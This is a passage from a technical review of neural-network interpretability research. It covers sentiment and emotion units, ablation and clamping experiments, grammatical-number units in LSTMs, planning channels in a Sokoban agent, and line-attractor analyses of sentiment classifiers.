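| Multiplicative LSTM, sentiment unit clamped | 70.7 ± 1.3 | 70.1 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-2, further trained on reviews | 67.0 ± 1.4 | 67.7 ± 1.2 |

Clamping the sentiment unit raised the share of generated reviews with the intended sentiment by 7.5 points on Amazon, about five standard errors, so it very likely had an effect there. It made no detectable difference on Yelp. Around 30% of the clamped reviews still had the wrong sentiment on both datasets. Classifier errors can't account for that, because the classifier was right about 96% of the time on real reviews. If it was equally accurate on generated ones, the true share with the intended sentiment on Amazon was about 72.5%.

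This effect is much weaker than the published samples suggest. However, Adelani and colleagues used their own implementation, and they always clamped the unit to the sentiment the starting text already had. A more informative experiment would clamp the unit to the opposite sentiment, or use no starting text, and would also clamp randomly chosen units for comparison.

### The unit in retrained networks

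To check whether the sentiment unit had arisen by luck, Radford and colleagues trained a second network for a later version of their paper, changing only how they parameterised the weights. Its best single unit, chosen on validation data, scored 92.42% on the IMDB test set, compared with 92.30% for the original unit. They took this to suggest that networks trained in this way converge on a sentiment unit.

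In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), Puri, Kirby and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA also repeated the training, using 128 processors to cut the time from a month to four hours. In their tests on a smaller machine, retrained networks of the original size scored between 91.7% and 92.5% on IMDB when the classifier used all the units, so faster training had lowered accuracy only slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest trained another network from scratch and reported that both this network and NVIDIA's had a strongly predictive sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign from the original, so high values meant unfavourable reviews.

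A unit's sign is arbitrary, so the change is unsurprising. It still matters to anyone who clamps the unit, because setting it to +1 should produce praise in one network and complaints in another.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for a sentiment unit appearing in all four networks. But the networks had essentially the same architecture and learned from the same reviews, so they show only that this combination reliably produces such a unit. OpenAI went further and wrote that the phenomenon was probably a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input, but networks this similar can't support that claim. The four networks also don't explain why sentiment ended up in one unit, although Radford and colleagues suggested that it might be because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately.

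### Leaving the unit out of the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest used the original network's published weights to train three classifiers on each of four datasets. One read all the units, one read all except the sentiment unit, and one read only the sentiment unit. Accuracy is again in percent:

| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
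| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving the unit out changed very little. On SST, accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87%, and Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that the unit seems to hinder performance there. But the published percentages match the standard SST test set of 1,821 sentences, on which this rise amounts to two sentences, far too few to show that the unit does harm.

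They also searched for other harmful units by leaving out each unit in turn and retraining the classifier. The best result was 92.15%, which is seven more sentences classified correctly than with all the units. The best of 4,096 attempts would probably beat the average by that much by chance, and leaving out several "harmful" units together did not substantially improve accuracy.

Radford and colleagues' well-known comparison of the sentiment unit with the full state, 92.30% against 92.88%, was made on IMDB, which happens to be the dataset where the unit comes closest to the full state. The bottom row of the table shows that relying on the unit alone increased the number of errors by 11% on IMDB, 24% on MR, 35% on CR and 39% on SST.

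The sentiment unit also did worse than most of the 1,000 classifiers that Donnelly and Roegiest trained on random sets of 100 units. A random set of 100 out of 4,096 units has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so its presence in some of the sets can't explain this. When Donnelly and Roegiest tested each unit by itself, some others came close to the sentiment unit, and any set that included one of them would benefit.

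### How weak units add up

A set of units can classify well even if each unit alone is barely better than guessing. Suppose each unit's value is $+m$ after a favourable review and $-m$ after an unfavourable one, plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A threshold at zero then classifies a review correctly with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to $m/\sigma$ of about 0.126, which makes $\sigma$ about eight times as large as $m$.

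Adding up $n$ such units multiplies the signal by $n$. If the noise in each unit is independent of the others, it partly cancels, and its standard deviation grows only by $\sqrt{n}$. The accuracy of the sum is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n} \, \frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

With 100 units, $\sqrt{n}$ is 10, and $\Phi(1.26)$ is just under 0.90. So 100 units that are each right 55% of the time reach almost 90% accuracy together, slightly more than the sentiment unit's 88.52% on SST. Removing any one unit lowers the accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. If each unit gave only a "favourable" or "unfavourable" label, the majority label would be right about 84% of the time, because the labels discard the strength of each unit's signal.

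The result depends heavily on independence. The next table shows the accuracy of the sum when the noise in every pair of units has the same correlation:

| Correlation between the noise of two units | Accuracy of 100 units | Limit with any number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 81% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 71% |

Units in a recurrent network receive the same text and one another's hidden values, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The calculation shows how a distributed representation can match a specialised unit, but the real network probably needed some units much better than 55%.

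The sentiment unit's errors overlap with those of the other units. On SST, the sentiment unit alone scored 88.52% and the other units scored 91.87%. Under the same model, two sources with these accuracies and independent noise would reach nearly 97% when combined, but the measured accuracy was 91.76%. Part of the overlap must come from sentences that are hard to judge by any method. The remaining overlap suggests that the sentiment unit and the other units carry much of the same information.

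### How both findings can be true

Radford et al. and Donnelly and Roegiest reached opposite conclusions about how much sentiment information the unit holds, but their measurements are compatible. One unit can be enough for a good classifier even though the remaining 4,095 are also enough, because the unit and the rest of the layer can hold the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment therefore refutes the claim that the network stores sentiment only in this unit. It has no bearing on clamping, because the unit still worked normally while the network read, and its hidden value fed into the gates of every other unit at every step.

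The other units may compute sentiment from the text independently, or they may pick it up from the sentiment unit. To find out which, someone could fix the sentiment unit at a neutral value while the network reads each review, then train a new classifier on the other units. If the classifier's accuracy stayed near 92%, the other units would not need the sentiment unit. If accuracy fell sharply, they would have been relying on it, which would also help explain how changing one value out of 4,096 can alter a whole review.

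Neither paper reports that experiment or measures whether the network predicts the next character less well without the unit, so it remained unclear whether the network normally uses the unit. Clamping the unit at an extreme value shows that the rest of the network responds to it. This makes normal use plausible but does not measure how much the network depends on the unit.

### Sentiment directions in transformers

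Researchers later ran the missing kind of removal experiment in transformers, on a direction instead of a unit. A *direction* is a weighted sum of all the values in a layer:

$$s = d_1 h_1 + d_2 h_2 + \dots + d_n h_n$$

A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) looked for sentiment directions in the *residual stream*, the list of values that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each token. The study used simple film reviews made from a template with a positive or negative adjective. One method sorted the activations for 60 adjectives into two clusters without labels and took the line between the clusters' centres as the direction. Other methods trained a linear classifier or searched for the direction along which altering the activations changed the model's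 answer most.

The methods found similar directions. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) noted in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, that these directions involved many coordinates rather than being sparse. They expected this, since nothing in a transformer's design makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream special. A search there for one "sentiment unit" would have missed most of the signal.

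To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues replaced the activation along it with an average value, at every token and in every layer, while the model classified reviews. They started from reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy before the intervention was 100%:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction, SST | Accuracy falls to 62% |
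| Remove a random direction, SST | Accuracy changes by less than 1 point |
| Remove the sentiment direction only at commas, SST | Accuracy falls to 82% |
| Remove the sentiment direction, IMDB | Accuracy falls to 57% |

Guessing would score 50%. The model had originally classified every review in the test correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the score, but disturbing random directions barely changed it. The model therefore depends on this direction for most of its ability to classify these reviews. Its score on SST remained 12 points above chance, so it may also use other sources of sentiment information.

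The comma result resembles how the LSTM's sentiment unit updated at the end of a sentence. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model stores a summary there and uses it later.

Tigges and colleagues also tested control with values that the model produces naturally. They paired positive and negative SST phrases and, in a single layer, replaced one phrase's value along the sentiment direction with the value from its opposite. This reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The test is more careful than clamping a unit at the limit of its range, and it measures how often the intervention works.

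The direction trained specifically to change the answer reversed 53.5% of answers, compared with 16.8% for the direction from the linear classifier and 14.8% for the one from clustering. So a direction that separates positive from negative text well can still control the answer poorly. Studies of other recurrent networks trained on sentiment have also described sentiment as a position along a line through the whole state.

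### Emotion neurons in recent models

Since 2025, researchers have returned to studying individual units, but in large sets. Most of these units are in the feed-forward blocks of transformers, where each unit has its own activation function. This makes a single coordinate more natural to examine there than in the residual stream.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, set out to extend the sentiment unit to six emotions in two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. For each unit $u$ they measured the share of tokens on which it was active in dialogues expressing each emotion, then divided these shares by their total to get proportions $p_{u,e}$. They selected the 1% of units with the lowest *entropy*:

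$$H_u = -\sum_e p_{u,e} \log p_{u,e}$$

Entropy is zero if a unit is active for only one emotion and highest if it is equally active for all six. It doesn't depend on how often the unit is active overall. A unit active on 50% of disgust tokens and 5% of the others gets the same score as one active on 0.05% and 0.005%, although the second could hardly affect most dialogues.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, this gave from 1,070 units (for surprise) to 1,882 (for anger) per emotion. Lee and colleagues then switched off each set and measured how well the model recognised the corresponding emotion. Accuracy for disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22%, but removing the happiness units had almost no effect, and without the anger units the model recognised anger slightly better. In the 70-billion-parameter model, removing the surprise units lowered accuracy from 93.17% to 73.83%, while removing the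 disgust units had almost no effect.

Lee and colleagues suggested that when accuracy doesn't fall, other units are compensating for the removed ones. The redundancy calculation shows that this is possible. But if a fall in accuracy confirms that emotion units exist and unchanged accuracy points to compensation, no result could count against the existence of such units. Supporting the explanation would require identifying the compensating units and showing that accuracy falls when both groups are removed. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that ordinary masking of units can have counterintuitive effects.

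The degree of specialisation may also vary between emotions. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined a multilingual model trained to classify emotions in short texts. Sadness appeared as sharp peaks in a few units, while joy was spread over many. They removed no units, so this pattern is only a correlation. The model was also weak at the task, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44 in the four languages tested.

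The closest recent counterpart to the original clamping experiment is a study of speech, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models to repeat a recording with a different emotion. They chose units using only the attempts that produced the right emotion and preserved the words. They then amplified those units, added a constant to them, kept them above a minimum value or set them to zero, and compared the results with those for random sets of the same size.

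They also applied the units for one emotion while requesting another, which helps distinguish an effect on a particular emotion from general disruption. On average, listeners preferred the altered recordings in 62% of paired comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Moderate amplification worked best, and stronger settings badly damaged the words.

Selecting units by how far their activity for one emotion exceeded their activity for the next gave more control than selecting them by entropy, as Lee and colleagues had done. Very small sets of units missed part of the emotional signal, and very large sets included units necessary for speech in general.

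## Units traced by removal: grammatical agreement, translation and planning

Donnelly and Roegiest left the sentiment unit out of a classifier but kept it in the network. Lakretz and colleagues removed units one at a time from a running language model to find out how it chooses between "greets" and "greet". They then worked out how the important units receive, store and pass on information, so their study combines more kinds of evidence than the work on quotation, word-boundary or sentiment units.

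### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

The model is an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that predicts the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. It learned from English Wikipedia, with no extra training on grammar. To test agreement, Lakretz and colleagues gave it the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms. They counted an answer as correct if the right form had the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

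The tests used 600 generated sentences for each combination of sentence type and grammatical number. In the simplest type, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "the boy greets". Other types insert adverbs ("the boy openly and deliberately greets"), a name ("the boy near Pat greets") or a second noun ("the boy near the car greets"). The hardest sentences have a second noun whose number differs from the subject's. In "the boys near the car greet", a network that matched the verb to the most recent noun would choose "greets".

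Lakretz and colleagues then held each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than ten points.

| Beginning of the sentence | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
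| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| Natural sentences of mixed types | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 seriously reduced agreement accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called them the plural unit and the singular unit. This pattern is stronger evidence of specialisation than the size of the drops in accuracy, because general damage to the network would have affected both kinds of subject.

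After phrases like "the boys near Pat", the network without unit 776 gave the singular verb a higher probability than the plural about 60% of the time. Its score of about 40% was below the 50% expected from guessing, so something else in the network must have been favouring the singular.

The natural sentences came from a standard test set. Removing the singular unit had no large effect on the network's performance on them, so a researcher who used only that set would have missed the unit.

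### How a number unit stores the subject

An LSTM unit can carry the number of the subject past another noun if its gates open and close at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues described the ideal sequence and compared it with the recorded gates. For the plural unit and "the boys near the car greet", the ideal looks like this:

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory | Output gate |
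|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | any |
| near | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | any |
| the | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | any |
| car | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | 1 |

At "boys", the unit clears its memory and writes −1. The input gate then stays closed for the next three words, so "car" does not change the memory. The network has to predict the verb after reading "car", so the output gate must be open at that step. If the subject is singular, the input gate stays closed and the memory stays near 0.

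Both number units follow this scheme closely, except that the input gate is still partly open on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that closing the gate late helps with compound nouns, whose number depends on the second noun. The late closing may also explain why the singular unit's memory is below −1 just before the verb. A unit that has fully cleared its memory can't get below −1 in a single write, so the singular unit probably writes again on the next word.

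The stored value affects the verb through the output layer, which multiplies each unit's hidden value by a separate weight for every word in the vocabulary. If the plural unit's hidden value is −0.8 and its weights are −0.5 for "greet" and 0.5 for "greets", the unit adds 0.4 to the score of "greet" and subtracts 0.4 from the score of "greets". The ratio of the probability of "greet" to that of "greets" is then 2.2 times what it would be without the unit.

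These weights are invented, but the real ones have the same pattern. In both number units, the weights for singular verbs and those for plural verbs form separate groups, with the signs needed when the stored value is negative. Two arbitrarily chosen units have no such separation.

### A unit that follows the structure of the sentence

In the toy quotation cell, the quotation marks controlled the gates. But no single character or word shows that a subject's verb has yet to appear, so the number units need information about sentence structure from elsewhere in the network.

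To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model that used all the units to predict how many grammatical phrases were open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this number rises to six at "teachers" and falls to two at "are". They selected the data so that the number did not simply increase with the word's position. The model predicted well ($R^2$ = 0.85), and a small group of units had unusually large weights in it.

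In sentences with an intervening noun, removing this group lowered agreement accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size did. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five tests and just short of significance in the other (p = 0.052).

The memory of unit 1150, one member of the group, rises between a subject and its verb and falls abruptly after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates the two.

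Unit 1150 also has very strong connections to the number units. When it is positive, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which lets them keep a stored number. The weights of these four connections lie between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average weight into those gates. The unit turns negative at the end of the dependency, and the same connections then help the number units store the number of a new subject.

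The weights show that unit 1150 can control the number units, but not how much they depend on it. No unit other than 776 and 988 had a comparable effect when removed alone, so other units probably help to maintain the gate values when 1150 is missing. Lakretz and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would cut only the four connections and check whether "car" then overwrites the number of "boys".

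### Agreement with a nearby verb

Removing any one unit did little harm to the network's performance on simple sentences such as "the boy greets". In these sentences, the network can also use the units that briefly store whether the latest noun is singular or plural.

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Their output weights also separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten did.

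The short-range units may also cause some of the network's mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two number units nearly always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suspected that the short-range units had outweighed them. So a network can produce the wrong output even when it depends on a unit that tracks the relevant property almost perfectly.

### The same mechanism in other networks

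Lakretz and colleagues wrote that their key findings held for other seeds and training settings, but gave no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) gave figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied one published network and trained 19 more that differed only in their seeds. In each network, they ranked the units by how much harm removing each one alone caused, then removed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten.

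For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy was 50% after two removals and then fell to about 10%, which means the networks almost always chose the singular verb. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same kind of gate pattern as in English.

The units differed in how they represented number. In seven of those 19 networks, one unit held both values, for example positive for plural and negative for singular. Training therefore reliably produced units that carry number past another noun, but it did not always produce separate units for singular and plural.

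Italian adjectives also agree with their nouns in gender, and the networks handled this in a similar way. Removing three units lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun, and to 52% for the reverse.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

If only a few units can carry grammatical number past another noun, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. In "the boy that the girls near the car love avoids the farmer", the network has to store the singular of "boy" until "avoids" and, in the meantime, the plural of "girls" until "love". The number units are already storing the number of "boy", while "car" disrupts the short-range units.

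Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb. When the two subjects differed in number, the published Italian network did choose the wrong inner verb in most sentences, usually matching it to the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, although that verb is further from its subject. It also did better than chance when the inner verb directly followed its own subject, and it made almost no errors when one clause ended before the next began.

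This strongly supports the circuit, because the researchers predicted the errors on sentences they had not used to find the units. But a network without such units might also fail on these sentences, because they are rare in ordinary text. In a related study, networks trained on an artificial language with dependencies nested up to five deep failed only at greater depths. The limit therefore seems to depend on the training text as well as the type of network.

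Lakretz and colleagues then tested whether people make similar mistakes. They asked 61 Italian-speaking students to read 540 sentences each, word by word, and report any errors. When the two subjects differed in number, the students missed more agreement errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, as predicted. But a longer inner clause did not significantly increase this effect, and people stayed slightly above chance where the network fell below it. The comparison offers some evidence about human memory for sentences, but it can't confirm or refute the role of units in the network.

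### Finding translation units without labels

Lakretz and colleagues started with one property and looked for the units that tracked it, but Bau and colleagues first looked for important units and then asked what those units tracked. They trained 18 translation networks on different parts of a United Nations text collection, three for each of five target languages and three only to copy English. They assumed that a unit was probably important if several networks had separately learned similar ones.

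One of their rankings scores each unit by its closest match in any other network:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(i) = \max_j |\rho(x_i, x_j)|$$

Here $x_i$ is the unit's activation over the words of a text, which needs no labels, $j$ runs over all the units in the other networks, and $\rho$ is the correlation.

Erasing units showed that the ranking identifies units that matter for translation. In an English–Spanish network, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of 500 units lowered the BLEU score by only 2 to 3 points, while removing the top 50 lowered it by 15 to 20. But many of the top units had little to do with grammar. Position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance in the highest-ranked unit's activation.

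Some of the lower-ranked units did track grammar. Bau and colleagues took a tense unit from an English–Arabic network and looked for its closest match in every other network. In 9 of the 15 translation networks, the matching unit was also the best single predictor of tense. In the networks that only copied English, the best match had a correlation of just 0.33. Copying a verb doesn't require information about its tense, so this is good evidence that the task affects which units develop.

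To control a translation, Bau and colleagues chose the units that best predicted a property of the translated word, then set them to new values at the corresponding English word. They counted a success if the translated word had the desired property. The results for English–Spanish were:

| Change | Units set | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
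| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The 67% figure understates the tense unit's influence, because setting the unit nearly always removed the old tense but did not always produce the new one. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, only 85 stayed in the past tense, while 311 ended up with neither tense.

In the published examples for some of the other languages, though, changing past to present took values far outside the range of an LSTM's hidden values (10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese). The Spanish example is better evidence, because a value of 0 was enough to produce the present tense.

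### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

Removal and control have also worked on recurrent networks that plan ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

Their three LSTM layers each have 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one unit per square of the board. The units in a channel share the same weights, so a claim about a channel is about the same kind of unit repeated across the board.

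*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes to find the network's plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They then tried to change the plan by adding the probes' weights to the activations at certain squares.

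They tested this on levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. Depending on the layer, the change made the player walk the long way in 90 to 99% of levels and push a box the long way in 56 to 81%. Random changes of similar size did so in an average of 28 to 34% of levels for the player and 4 to 32% for the box. The random results varied widely, so some random changes must have worked quite often.

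In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels could replace the probes. For example, a channel for pushing boxes right is active at the squares from which the network will later push a box right. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes over.

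Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye and classified 59 as *path channels*, which hold planned moves. To test this, they set only the part of a channel's state carried over from earlier steps to zero and let the network recompute the rest from the current board. This removes what the channel remembers while keeping its activations close to normal:

| Channels whose carried-over state was removed | Fall in the share of levels solved |
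|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row compares the removal of equal numbers of channels, because removing 59 could do more harm than removing 37 regardless of what they contained. Losing the path channels was still about four times as harmful.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed channels to make the network choose a different next move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the channels for the player's path. They said the second figure was lower because the player's channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box. With probes, the figures were 82.5% and 20.7%.

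Four channels that pass the next move to the output were the most effective for control, at 99.7%. They are among the 37 channels whose memory could be removed with little loss of performance, presumably because the network recomputes the next move at every step. High control can therefore mean only that a channel is close to the output. The evidence that the network stores a plan comes instead from removing the memory of the path channels.

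Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the connections between channels in this network. Some weights extend a planned path one square at a time. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 allowed the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. Other connections make competing directions suppress each other. When the researchers cut the ones between "down" and "right" on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. No one reported a similar test of the connections from unit 1150 to the number units.

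An automatic version of the labelling found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of four networks trained from other seeds, compared with 38 labelled by hand in the main network. But such channels are easier to find than units in a text model, because the network's design already assigns units to squares and there are only four directions to represent. Even so, 29 of the path channels combine several directions, and 21 of the other channels have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not explain when the network switches from one box to another.

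### What zero means

Zero can be one of a unit's normal values, as in the toy quotation cell. In the English agreement network, the plural unit's memory stays near zero after a singular subject, which would explain why removing the unit hardly affected agreement with singular subjects. Holding the memory at zero in "the boys near the car" puts the unit in roughly the state it would have if the subject were singular.

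In the Italian networks that use one unit for both singular and plural, zero lies between the two values. Setting the unit to zero therefore removes the number information without replacing it with the opposite value. So two networks could depend equally on their number units and still respond differently to ablation.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, avoided choosing a value in advance. They changed the hidden state $h$ of the English agreement network to

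$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

where $m$ is 1 for the units to be changed and 0 for the others, and $b$ contains their new values. A training procedure chose both, so as to make the network prefer the wrong verb form while changing few units and disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

Changing three or four units at every word reversed the choice of verb in 99.3% of cases. The procedure selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them, so a quite different method identified the same two units. It set both to nonzero values: −1.00 in one direction of change and 0.52 in the other for unit 776, and 0.19 and −1.00 for unit 988.

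De Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the selected units have no other discernible role is too strong, because their procedure was designed to pick units and values with few side effects. The results show that these values disturb little else, but other values of the same units might disturb more.

### Units that single removals miss

The procedure also selected four units that had not stood out when Lakretz and colleagues removed units one at a time. It selected two of them, units 79 and 498, in every run. By Lakretz and colleagues' numbering, all four are in the first layer, whereas every unit they had identified was in the second.

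These units can evidently influence the choice of verb, though the network may not normally need them to make it. Some may help to store the subject's grammatical number in memory. In another version of the experiment, De Cao and colleagues changed units only at the subject, five on average, and still reversed 88.8% of the choices. On five networks trained from other seeds, they reversed 88.7% with a similar number of units.

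The ten short-range units are a clearer case of redundancy, because removing them together caused harm that removing them one at a time had not revealed. There are about $4 \times 10^{24}$ ways to choose ten of the network's 1,300 units, so no one could find such a group by testing every combination. Lakretz and colleagues found the short-range group by looking at output weights and activity, and used ablation only to confirm its role.

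The task also affects how much a single removal reveals. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* removed each unit in turn from LSTMs with 128 units. In a network that classified handwritten digits, some units mattered far more than others. In one that classified the structure of proteins, the error rate stayed nearly the same whichever unit was removed. That network must still use some of its units, so the result shows only that it can lose any one of them with little effect on its error rate.

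### Damage does not reveal function

Even when removing a part has a large effect, that effect doesn't show what the part did. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip that engineers fully understand. The chip, used in early home computers and game consoles, has 3,510 transistors. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

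Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game. No transistor is specialised for a game, though the usual logic of such experiments might label some of these "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor takes part in simple operations such as adding two numbers, and a game fails if it depends on an operation that no longer works.

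Jonas and Kording suggested that removing parts of the chip would be more informative if it could be made to repeat a single operation. Testing a network on the agreement sentences comes close to this. "The boys near the car" and "the boy near the cars" differ only in number, so a unit that matters for only one of them probably doesn't do something as general as reading nouns or predicting verbs.

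Removal alone couldn't distinguish a unit that stores the subject's number from one that only favours plural verbs when another part of the network has stored the number, because removing either would make the network choose the wrong verb after plural subjects. The recorded memory values distinguish the two, because unit 776 takes on its value at "boys" and keeps it while the network reads "near the car".

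## Explanations that use the whole hidden state

The activations of 650 units can also serve as the coordinates of a single point in a 650-dimensional space, which moves with each new word. Most of the researchers discussed so far tried to interpret individual coordinates, but others study how the point moves and don't expect any single coordinate to have a meaning.

### Fixed points and line attractors

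A *fixed point* is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. If nearby states move towards it, it is an *attractor*. The self-refreshing quotation cell has two attractors, near +1 and −1, so it can store one of two values. A running total needs many more fixed points, which a *line attractor* provides in a continuous row. A state pushed off the line moves back to it but otherwise stays where it is, so its position along the line can store a quantity.

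Two units are enough for an example. Leaving out the usual squashing, let

$$h_1' = 0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + x, \qquad h_2' = 0.25\,h_1 + 0.75\,h_2$$

where $x$ is 1 for a favourable word, −1 for an unfavourable one and 0 for any other. Without input, every state with $h_1 = h_2$ is a fixed point, and these states form a diagonal line. The difference between the two units halves at each step, so any other state approaches the line.

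| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| food | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| great | 1.62 | 0.38 | 2 |
| service | 1.31 | 0.69 | 2 |
| awful | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1 |
| parking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The sum is always the number of favourable words minus the number of unfavourable ones. Neither unit shows this difference by itself. After "awful", unit 1 is almost back to zero and unit 2 is at its highest value so far.

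### A line in networks trained on reviews

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and SST, and used an LSTM trained on Yelp as their main example.

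The researchers recorded the trained network's states on 1,000 test reviews and applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM varied along many more directions, so training produced this simpler structure.

To find fixed points, they searched for states that the update $F$ barely moves when the input is zero, by minimising

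$$q = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

They started each search from a state that the network reaches in normal use and kept the results with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. The roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a single curve, which ran in nearly the same direction as the output weights, so moving along it changes the network's output. When the researchers started the network from a randomly chosen state it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

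They then measured how long the network remembers its position. Close to a fixed point the update is nearly linear, and it can be split into directions that each shrink by their own factor $\lambda$ (an *eigenvalue*) at every step. A displacement along such a direction falls to about 37% of its size after

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

words. For the slowest direction, $\tau$ was about 1,000 words, and for the next two it was about 100. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, a displacement therefore keeps 84% of its size along the slowest direction and 17% along the other two. The slowest direction ran along the curve of fixed points. Favourable words pushed the state one way along it, unfavourable words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that nearly all their networks were essentially counting positive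 and negative words.

Like Graves's derivatives, this evidence describes the effect of small changes, but to the state as well as the input. The linear approximation is accurate only over short distances. Its error was about 10% for a single step, and the errors built up over a review until the linear version classified much worse than the LSTM.

Counting words also works very well on these reviews. A classifier that ignores word order scored 88.53% on IMDB, higher than any of the four networks. On Yelp it scored 93.37% against the LSTM's 95.05%, so the line leaves a small part of the LSTM's performance unexplained.

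Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on single units. Most units have no clear interpretation, and earlier work had suggested that those that do are no more important to a network than the rest. To support the first reason, they plotted every unit's activation during two reviews. The plot does look inscrutable, but this is again inspection by eye. They did not report how well the best single unit follows the line, so one of their units might follow it closely.

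### What the line missed

A network that only counts words can't account for how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of Yelp reviews and found that their best network's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, so it used word order.

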